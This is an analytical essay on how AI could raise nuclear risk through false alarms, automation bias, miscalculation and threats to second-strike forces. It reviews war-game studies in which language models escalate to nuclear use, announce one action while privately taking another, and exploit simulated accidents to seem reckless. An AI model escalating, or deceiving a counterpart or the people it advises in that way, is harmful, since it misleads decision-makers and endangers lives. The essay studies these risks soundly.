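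McDonnell and colleagues add that most of the other available data comes from peacetime, because crises and wars are rare and seldom resemble each other. They imagine an AI system that monitors an adversary's nuclear forces and gives too much weight to routine changes in their movements. Its output goes into a second system that produces strategic warning for leaders. The second system could work perfectly and still pass on the first one's mistake.

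A classifier is most reliable on inputs similar to its training data. Designers or operators had not prepared for the moon echo, the sunlit clouds or the Norwegian rocket. Conventional software failed on some of these too, so the problem predates AI. But rule-based software often stops or gives an obvious error when its rules do not apply, whereas a classifier will usually still produce a score, which may be high. War would make unfamiliar inputs more common, because the enemy would be jamming radars and might have destroyed some of the satellites.

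Some AI systems can report things that are not in their data. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that detects an object where there is none. In a warning system, that object could be a missile. A language model that summarises sensor reports could do similar damage by shortening "one unconfirmed track" to "a track".

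Saltini points out that such errors can occur without a malfunction, because these models work with statistical patterns and will sometimes be wrong even when they run exactly as built. A warning system's report of missiles that do not exist still counts as a technical false alarm, because the system has failed at its job.

Finding out why a large AI model gave a particular answer is often difficult. When Strategic Air Command saw a strange reading in 1980, it could call NORAD, whose officers could check the sensors. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, imagines the same call about a display generated by AI. The call might not resolve the question, because NORAD might not know how the AI had produced the display either. Some methods make models easier to interpret, but Saltini judged in early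 2025 that they always reduce the performance of large models to some degree. A military that wanted the most accurate warnings might therefore choose a system its officers understood less well.

**Automation bias** is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The best evidence that it could affect nuclear warning comes from the false alarms of June 1980, which did not involve AI.

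At that time NORAD's computers continuously sent other command centres the number of missiles detected, normally zero, partly to check that the line worked. Then a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents began to replace some of the zeros with twos. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.

Officers there also had direct data from the satellites and radars that watched for submarine missiles, which showed no attack. They still sent bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. Later a display, probably the one at the Pentagon, showed that 220 ICBMs had already landed. By then officers at every command post were convinced that the displayed data was wrong. Even so, the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the alert level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The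 alarm lasted 33 minutes. When the fault returned three days later, Strategic Air Command sent the crews out again.

A Senate report defended the order to the bomber crews as a reasonable precaution, and Podvig accepts that it was arguably reversible. He is more troubled that officers gave so much weight to a display their own sensors contradicted. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people follow checklists, and the checklists had no option for a machine that nobody trusted. By contrast, Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, warned President Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The outcome fits both views, because the people involved acted on the alarm before they stopped it.

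AI might strengthen this tendency by being right most of the time. Petrov had doubts partly because he knew that Soviet warning systems were patchy, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. An officer whose system had been correct for ten years would have less reason to doubt it and less practice at spotting its mistakes. McDonnell and colleagues expect this loss of skill. They also warn that people may make the opposite error and distrust a system that is right. Such distrust would make a false alarm less dangerous, but it might also lead officers to ignore a correct report that there was no attack.

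The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes how automation bias could gradually turn the person who makes the decision into someone who only watches the machine make it. This is plausible, but the memo supports it with argument rather than experiments on warning crews. The 1980 case does provide evidence about such crews, but it is only one case and involved much simpler technology.

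AI could also contribute to an unauthorised launch. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a system that passes launch authority to the most senior surviving commander who can still reach the forces. If it wrongly registered the leadership as dead, and another system sent launch orders automatically, people might have little time to intervene. This could happen even if each system had passed its own tests. The scenario would require a state to automate two very sensitive functions at once, so it seems much less likely than a false alarm.

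### Why independence matters more than accuracy

Even a sensor that is almost always right can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates of the real risk.

Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *s* the chance that a sensor raises an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* the chance that it raises one on a day without an attack. The probability that an alarm means a real attack is then:

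P(attack | alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the chance of a true alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 100,000, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 1 in 10,000. Over a million days there would be about 10 attacks, and the sensor would detect 9.9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of the roughly 110 alarms would be real.

With a second sensor of the same quality, an attack could be counted as confirmed only if both sensors raise an alarm. If they are fully independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is *f* × *f*, or 1 in 100 million. Over a million days, both would detect about 9.8 of the 10 attacks, and there would be 0.01 joint false alarms. A joint alarm would therefore be real about 99.9% of the time.

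But suppose both sensors send their data through the same AI system, whose errors make the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms. There would then be about 50 joint false alarms in a million days, and the same 9.8 detected attacks. The chance that a joint alarm is real falls to about 16%, not much better than with one sensor.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
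|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 10 | 50% |
| Two sensors that share half their false alarms | 50 | 16% |
| Two such sensors, each with a tenth as many false alarms | 5 | 66% |
| Two fully independent sensors of the original quality | 0.01 | 99.9% |

Cutting each sensor's false alarm rate tenfold helps much less than making the two sensors independent. A single sensor would match the independent pair only if it gave a false alarm no more than about once in 270,000 years. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the single sensor never missed an attack, only 9% of its alarms would still be real.

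Even a small overlap in false alarms makes a joint alarm much less reliable. If the second sensor repeated one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, the chance that a joint alarm was real would fall from 99.9% to about 91%.

Two sensors can look independent when they are not. In 1979, screens at three headquarters showed the false attack because all three were displaying the same bad data. AI could make this kind of problem harder to notice. A program that merges satellite and radar data into a single threat score is useful to a busy officer, but an officer who sees only the score can't tell whether the satellite and radar agree. Using a separate AI model for each sensor would help, although models trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes.

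Requiring two alarms, as in the example, also doubles the share of real attacks that go unconfirmed, from about 1% to 2%, which a military that plans to launch on warning may not accept. The chance of an attack also varies from day to day. If leaders in a crisis guessed that it was 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the single sensor would look about 91% likely to be real, even though the sensor had not changed. Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents, similarly argued that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had come during serious political tension or at the same time as a Soviet missile test.

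### The case that AI would reduce accidents

The argument for AI in warning systems starts from the same history. People and old computers made these mistakes, and better software might have caught them. Agahi sees particular value in software that spots faulty sensors, because technical failures caused several past false alarms. The review by McDonnell and colleagues cites Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who expect AI to help prevent false positives and close calls. It also cites Jaganath Sankaran's proposal for a system that, when everyone feared an attack, would generate arguments that no launch was taking place.

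Sankaran's idea fits the calculation above particularly well. A system that looks for innocent explanations would add much more by using data the main warning system does not use than by reprocessing the same data, because it would be closer to an independent check.

McDonnell and colleagues also describe uses for AI in maintenance and inspection. AI could predict when a part is about to fail, so that crews can replace it first. Since a failing chip caused the June 1980 alarms, this kind of maintenance might prevent some accidents without AI having to assess an attack. AI could also find defective components before they reach a weapon or a warning satellite.

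Many of the repairs after 1980 did not need AI. NORAD changed the format of its messages, and the military set up a separate computer for tests. A simple rule comparing the displayed number of missiles with the sensor data might have caught the 1980 fault at once. AI is more useful where simple rules fail, as they might have with the sunlight that set off the 1983 false alarm, but those unusual cases are also the hardest to train it for.

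Supporters also hope AI will give leaders more time. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it could speed up the assessment of an attack and the transmission of orders, which they say takes 5 to 15 minutes. Any minutes saved could give the president longer to decide. AI could save little time in detecting a launch, because US satellites already do so within about a minute. Leaders would still have to wait for independent confirmation until the missile entered a radar's field of view. If rivals used AI to attack faster, leaders could lose the time they had gained.

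Some supporters of AI in nuclear work want it for planning rather than warning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) proposes that military planners use it to predict how an adversary would react to a strike. That could affect the risk of miscalculation but would do little to prevent a false alarm.

Saltini thinks that AI is most useful in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight, and that its failure should never be able to cause a catastrophe. For accidents, the calculation suggests that AI is likely to help if it adds a separate check to the existing ones, and likely to do harm if it replaces several checks with one.

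Experience in service could not confirm this for a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor gives a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000, its operators would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. For the independent pair, they would need more than 800,000 years. The evidence would have to come from tests, and several are possible:

- Engineers could run the AI silently alongside the existing system and compare their errors. In 1979 and 1980, US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about real signals, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening. Records like these would provide many harmless events to test on.
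- They could replay data resembling the 1960, 1983 and 1995 false alarms, after checking that the AI had not trained on those cases.
- Warning crews could work through simulated alarms with and without the AI, including some in which it was deliberately wrong. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- Specialists could attack the system as an enemy would, and watch how both the software and its operators responded.

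If crews with AI rejected more false alarms than crews without it and still recognised the simulated attacks, that would be good evidence for the supporters' case. If they accepted the planted errors more often, a better average score for the software would not make up for it. These tests could reveal some shared faults, but they could not show that two sensors were fully independent. To show that, engineers would have to trace every component, model and set of training data the sensors have in common, which is one use of fault-tree analysis.

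## Miscalculation: wrong judgements in a crisis

A nuclear war could also begin through miscalculation, when a leader makes a wrong judgement even though every radar, satellite and computer in the nuclear system is working. For example, a leader might correctly learn that an enemy has bombed a command post or broken into a military network, but misjudge what the enemy intends to do next.

Much of the research on AI and miscalculation concerns inadvertent escalation, in which one side's conventional (non-nuclear) acts look to the other like a threat to its nuclear forces. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) starts from the work of Barry Posen, an American political scientist, who identified three causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which states often alarm each other with measures they mean as defensive. The second is that information in wartime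 is confusing and incomplete. The third is that many armed forces prefer offensive plans, which can endanger an enemy's nuclear weapons or command posts during a conventional campaign.

All three causes existed before AI, but AI could make each of them worse even if it is never used in a nuclear system. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025) therefore focuses on AI in conventional forces.

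### Less time to decide

Militaries use decision-support software to organise information, predict what an enemy will do and recommend responses. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one of them has much better software:

1. Its forces find targets and plan strikes in hours instead of days.
2. The enemy has to answer each strike sooner or risk losing more of its forces.
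3. The enemy's leader has less time to ask what the strikes are for, so he relies more on the assessment his own software produces.
4. The assessment is confident and wrong. It treats a limited offensive as the start of an attack on his nuclear forces.
5. He puts those forces on alert, or uses them, because waiting for better evidence seems more dangerous.

The fourth step involves judging an enemy's intentions, which AI does badly, according to SIPRI. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws and sensors can track it. There is much less to observe about intentions, and the software has to infer them from actions that may have several explanations.

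AI could give leaders more time by speeding up their own side's work, as it could in early warning. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the need to fight "at machine speed" could cause unintended escalation.

These two effects can occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader must respond within 24 hours of an enemy's move, and his staff need 10 of those hours to assess the move and send out orders. He has 14 hours left to think. If AI cuts his staff's work to 2 hours, he has 22. But if the enemy's AI-assisted forces also cut the time he has to respond to 8 hours, he has only 6 hours to think, less than half of what he had when neither side used AI.

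The leader can reduce *a*, but *T* depends largely on his enemy. Software that gives its owner more time to think can therefore leave a rival with less.

SIPRI expects the danger to be greatest for states that can launch within minutes, such as Russia and the United States. France has no policy of launching on warning, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from the launchers, so a hasty judgement in those countries would take longer to lead to a launch. China would lose some of that delay if it kept more of its new silo missiles loaded. SIPRI also thinks that requiring several people to approve nuclear use at different points would help. It cites no crisis in which this chain of events happened, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how the software works.

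### Strikes on shared command systems

Nuclear and conventional forces often use the same equipment, which researchers call entanglement. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect conventional missile attacks as well as nuclear ones. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A command post or radio relay can also serve both kinds of forces, and an attacker may want to destroy it for purely conventional reasons:

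1. A state at war uses targeting software to find the sites that matter most to the enemy's air defences.
2. The software ranks one command post highly because a lot of radio traffic passes through it. Nothing in its data shows that the post also relays orders to nuclear missile units.
3. An officer with dozens of other targets to review approves the strike.
4. The enemy loses contact with some of its missile units and cannot tell whether the attacker meant to cut them off.
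5. Its leader concludes that an attack on the missiles will come next.

The leader is right that the enemy has damaged his nuclear command system. His mistake is about the purpose of the strike.

Even without AI, officers could target a command post without knowing that it serves a state's nuclear forces. Software that proposes hundreds of targets could make this mistake more likely, because officers have less time for each target and may not be able to find out why the software chose it. Software could also prevent the mistake by checking every target against a list of suspected nuclear sites. But the list would depend on good intelligence, and states have good reasons to hide which command posts serve their nuclear forces.

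Johnson thinks the risk of miscalculation would be especially high in a war between the United States and China, because American planners tend to favour attacks on an enemy's command systems and China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces. He adds that Chinese analysts often overestimate US military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. If Chinese leaders thought American targeting software was nearly perfect, they would be less likely to believe that it had picked a nuclear command post by accident.

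The war in Ukraine provides some evidence. SIPRI cites several Ukrainian attacks with AI-enabled drones on Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine put more emphasis on attacks from air and space, explicitly including drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use. But Russia did not respond to the attacks with nuclear weapons.

A nuclear-armed state can suffer some damage to its nuclear forces and warning network without concluding that a nuclear attack is under way, as Russia has in its war with Ukraine. The Russian case is weaker evidence about a war between two nuclear-armed states. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow.

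### State intrusions into nuclear command networks

A state's hackers might enter a rival's command network only to read its messages. The same access may also let them block or alter those messages, so the rival could see the spying as preparation for an attack.

Suppose the rival discovers the intrusion during a crisis. Its engineers can work out what the hackers' code has done so far, but not what the hackers plan to do with it. The rival's leader fears that his missile units will soon stop receiving orders, and that a first strike will follow. He faces what strategists call "use it or lose it" pressure to fire his weapons while he still can. Johnson also refers to prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who expects to lose his nuclear forces might therefore take greater risks than he would in calmer times.

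The same fear could arise from an attack on a satellite. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker might want only to disrupt the conventional war, but the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

AI could make these discoveries more common. It could help hackers enter more networks, including some they do not know are connected to nuclear forces. An AI agent ordered to explore a conventional network might move into a nuclear one that no one chose as a target. Defenders could also use AI to find intruders, which would make their networks safer but might, during a crisis, uncover an old spying operation that looks like a new threat.

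States also differ in how seriously they take such intrusions. Johnson wrote in 2021 that Chinese analysts were acutely aware that hackers might attack their nuclear command systems. Russian strategists seemed calmer and regarded information warfare as an extension of peacetime politics. A government that considers an intrusion routine may not realise how alarming it looks to a rival. The United States has also allegedly used cyberweapons to make Iran and North Korea less confident in their weapons, which gives other states a reason to suspect hostile intent.

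Johnson's argument relies mainly on military doctrine and analysts' writing. These sources are good evidence that governments worry about intrusions, but weaker evidence of what a leader would do after finding one.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Autonomous weapons add another uncertainty, because an observer can see what a machine did without knowing whether anyone ordered it. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that navies could build autonomous vessels to follow nuclear-armed submarines. A vessel programmed to keep its distance could still steer into a submarine if its software misjudged the submarine's turn.

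To the submarine's government, the collision might have been an attempt to disable part of its nuclear force. The vessel's owner says nobody ordered the collision, but the denial proves little, as with an AI agent's intrusion. The submarine's government sinks the vessel and sends warships to protect its other submarines. The owner, who knows the collision was a mistake, sees this as unprovoked escalation.

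This collision counts as miscalculation, like the one in Johnson's Taiwan scenario, because the vessel is a conventional weapon. A similar failure in Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously, would count as an accident.

The uncertainty could also help prevent a war. A leader who wants to avoid one can publicly accept that the machine malfunctioned, especially if nobody has died. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and they write that accidents between states have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. That record is reassuring, but it comes mostly from crewed forces, whose commanders could ask the crews what had happened.

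### Language models as national leaders

Real nuclear crises are too rare to show how often any of this would happen, so researchers have run simulated ones in which language models play national leaders or advise them. The three main experiments measure how far the models escalate, and one also measures how well they judge their opponents.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model controlled all eight countries in each simulation. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions. The list of 27 possible actions ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack.

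The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They used three starting scenarios: no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario, for a total of 150 simulations.

They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each action at level *x* as 2^*x* − 4. A peaceful step at level 1 scored −2 and a nuclear attack at level 6 scored 60, so 30 peaceful steps offset one nuclear attack. All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its score over the two weeks. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn.

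GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. In the scenario without a crisis, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but they averaged 1.2 per simulation because eight countries were acting for 14 days. For GPT-4-Base, the share was about 7%.

The cyberattack scenario had no consistent effect. Compared with the scenario without a crisis, average scores were higher for GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat and lower for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. However, the cyberattack did not target a nuclear command network, and these models are long out of date.

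In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

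At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum (some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text explains that it did not). No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time.

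The models' predictions are the most direct evidence about miscalculation in these experiments. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fear Gemini's larger nuclear arsenal and rely on conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes.

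Payne also counts as a misjudgement a game in which Gemini predicted a nuclear threat just before all-out war. But GPT-5.2 had chosen only a "final nuclear warning", which the accident rule escalated to all-out war, so Gemini's prediction was closer to GPT-5.2's choice than to the outcome.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, was 175, about the level of nuclear posturing. With one, it was 900, above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four open-ended games.

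This result suggests what a leader might do if he believed he would soon lose his chance to act, but it is weak evidence about the effects of having less time to decide. Although the models knew that the game would soon end, Payne does not report giving them less time to think about each move. He also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

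His accident rule comes closer to testing acts that nobody ordered. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models tried to benefit from their own accidents. Gemini, for instance, decided to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. A government that reasoned the same way after its drone misfired might choose not to explain the mistake.

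*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a very large number of separate questions instead of the game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies developing military decision systems for the US government. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

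The researchers changed which country the model was advising, and sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. They gave every version to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two countries' real nuclear policies also differ.

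The models' answers were also often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Where the experiments conflict

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Eight countries, 14 turns | Two leaders, up to 40 turns | Single multiple-choice questions |
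| Models | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Size | 150 simulations | 21 games | About 380,000 responses |
| Nuclear use | Up to 0.21% of actions, or about 7% for GPT-4-Base | At least one side in 95% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Human players | None | None | None |

The sharpest conflict is over GPT-5.2, which both 2026 studies tested. It used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games in Payne's study, but in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues.

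Part of the gap comes from the way the two studies count. A game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, and one use is enough to put the game in Payne's total. If a model has a probability *p* of choosing nuclear use on each turn, and its choices are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* turns is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. With *p* at 2%, GPT-5.2 would have used nuclear weapons in about 20% of them. The number of turns alone can't explain the difference between 20% and 100%. The most likely reason is that, in the game, an opponent was fighting back, territory was changing hands and defeat at the deadline was final.

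The studies also differ on how much pressure matters. When Jensen and colleagues added the sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose significantly for only three of the eight models, and by no more than about 8 percentage points. Payne's deadlines had a far larger effect on GPT-5.2. Both results can hold if a model responds more to a losing position that develops over many turns than to a warning in the text.

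It is unclear whether a model has a stable character, although Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman". Each pair of models met only six times, across different scenarios, so there is little evidence that repeating the games would give the same results. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play.

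The results of Jensen and colleagues give more reason for doubt. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same answer all five times to only 25% of escalation questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72%, but it is hard to place on a scale from cautious to aggressive because it chose both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model.

In all three experiments, models sometimes recommended or chose nuclear options, and it was hard to predict when. The rates varied too much between experiments to support a single figure for the chance that AI in general would use nuclear weapons.

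### From simulated leaders to real advisers

One objection to these experiments is that they give models a role that no government has said it will give them. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that "no one proposes" letting language models make nuclear decisions.

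The usual reply is that a model could influence the decision as an adviser. An official might use one to summarise a rival's messages, predict the rival's next move or draft a list of options. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders with too much information to absorb might start to follow a model's proposals with little thought, in effect letting the model make the decision. SIPRI points out that the wording and layout of a model's output can shape the conclusions people draw, so even a model that recommends nothing could affect a leader's judgement. A president with full authority over nuclear weapons could still miscalculate after reading a model's assessment that a rival's resolve was cracking, which was Claude's assessment of GPT-5.2.

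This reply convincingly describes how harm could happen, but none of the three experiments tested it, because no person received the models' advice. A president also hears from intelligence officers, generals and diplomats, who may disagree with the model. Good advice from a model could also prevent a miscalculation, and in Payne's open-ended games the models often predicted their opponents fairly well.

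Researchers could test the reply by running a crisis exercise with experienced officials and letting only half of them consult a model. They could set the adversary's true intentions in advance, then count how many officials in each group misjudged them.

Critics also object, with good evidence, that the results depend on the instructions and the moves that researchers give the models. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their own questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its instructions, which said that "this opportunity may not come again".

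A short list of moves does not explain everything, though. Payne's models had eight ways to make concessions and ignored all of them.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer only limited insight into how real crises escalate. Keay gives his own models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and runs hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, states tend to start using nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a conventional campaign, and that use usually remains limited.

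He reports reaching similar conclusions from exercises with human players and from his own political and military analysis. This support is not fully independent, because he had already given the models lessons from war games. His commentary gives no figures, so readers cannot compare his rates of nuclear use with Payne's.

The lack of human players is the most serious gap. Without them, nobody can tell whether a model is more aggressive than the people it would advise. The simulations by Rivera and colleagues had no human participants, although SIPRI cites them for the claim that models often chose more escalatory options than people did. Rivera and colleagues only contrasted their results with earlier war games, in which people tended to be more cautious.

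Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the same difference would appear in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers to their own questions because experts can disagree sharply, and a fair comparison would need many of them.

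A model can also choose a nuclear option without miscalculating. It might understand its opponent perfectly and still recommend a nuclear threat, which would be deliberate use if a leader followed the advice. Only Payne's study recorded what the models expected their opponents to do, so only his results can show when a model misjudged its opponent.

For these reasons, the experiments cannot give the probability that AI would lead to a nuclear war. They are much better at showing that a particular model is unreliable. A defence ministry could test a model before giving it to its analysts by asking the same crisis questions many times, in several languages and with different deadlines. If the answers moved between restraint and nuclear threats for no good reason, the ministry should not rely on the model. Consistent answers would not show that the model was safe, because it could make the same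 mistake every time.

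## Deliberate use: fear of a disarming strike, and automated threats

A leader could also choose to use or threaten nuclear weapons without misreading anyone. If his rival will soon be able to destroy all his missiles, a nuclear threat may look like his best remaining option. Or he may want to invade a neighbour and use a nuclear threat to keep its allies out of the war. AI could encourage such choices by making hidden weapons easier to find and threats harder to take back.

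### The tracking argument

The argument about hidden weapons has five steps:

1. AI combines data from satellites, drones, sonar and intercepted messages faster than analysts can.
2. Mobile missile launchers and submarines become easier to find.
3. A state that can find them can destroy them before they fire.
4. Its rival can no longer rely on its second-strike capability.
5. The rival scatters its weapons, builds more of them or plans to fire early in a crisis.

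In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike thinkable again. Such a strike could start and end a war within hours. The stronger state might not need to strike, because if both sides knew it could disarm its rival, it could demand concessions that no nuclear-armed state would make today.

The first two steps are easiest to picture on land. Horowitz and colleagues discuss an estimate that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft watching in between, could track mobile launchers in real time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour (a speed chosen for illustration) would cover 16 kilometres between satellite passes. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker has to know where the launcher will be when the warhead lands.

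Crews can also hide launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Radar satellites work through cloud, but one of their modes detects only moving targets and another covers only a small area, according to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, which is a sample application and so a weak source. The first mode would miss a parked launcher, and the second would help only if the operator already knew roughly where to look.

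In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers if China took simple countermeasures. He still thought the launchers might not survive, because the US arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by bombarding the whole area where a launcher might be. The study predates modern machine learning, so it is better evidence about how launchers can hide than about how well a state could now search for them.

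Submarines are harder to find. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out the strongest argument that they could be tracked. A submarine makes some noise, its steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and it may leave a faint wake that radar satellites could detect. AI might combine these weak signals, while underwater drones patrolled constantly.

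Winter-Levy doubts this would work. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound. Shipping is making the oceans noisier, and submarines are getting quieter. Submarines are already so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. Underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A navy can also mislead a search by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

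These doubts still matter even though AI is improving quickly, because many of them concern sensors and seawater. Better software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches a sensor.

Some historical evidence supports the opposing view. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could leave a country similarly vulnerable until it adapts. The risk differs between countries, since Britain relies entirely on submarines while Russia and China also have road-mobile missiles.

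### How many launchers would survive

Even very good tracking may not be good enough for a disarming strike. Suppose a state has ten launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is:

1 − *q*^10

The table gives the result for three values of *q*, and for larger forces.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (*q*) | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 20 survives | At least one of 100 survives |
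|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 18% | 63% |

An attacker who destroys nine launchers in ten on average would still probably leave at least one. The chance of destroying all ten rises most as *q* goes from 0.9 to 0.99, but that improvement is hard to achieve because the attacker has to find each launcher, track it until the warhead arrives, and destroy it. If each of these steps works 95% of the time, *q* is only about 0.86, and the attacker has a 21% chance of destroying all ten.

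Assuming independence could make the defender look safer than it is. An attacker would probably use one tracking system against all ten launchers. An attacker that broke into the network that sends the launchers orders, for example, might learn where all of them were. In the extreme case, either all ten launchers survive or none does. With *q* at 0.9, the chance that at least one survives then falls from 65% to 10%.

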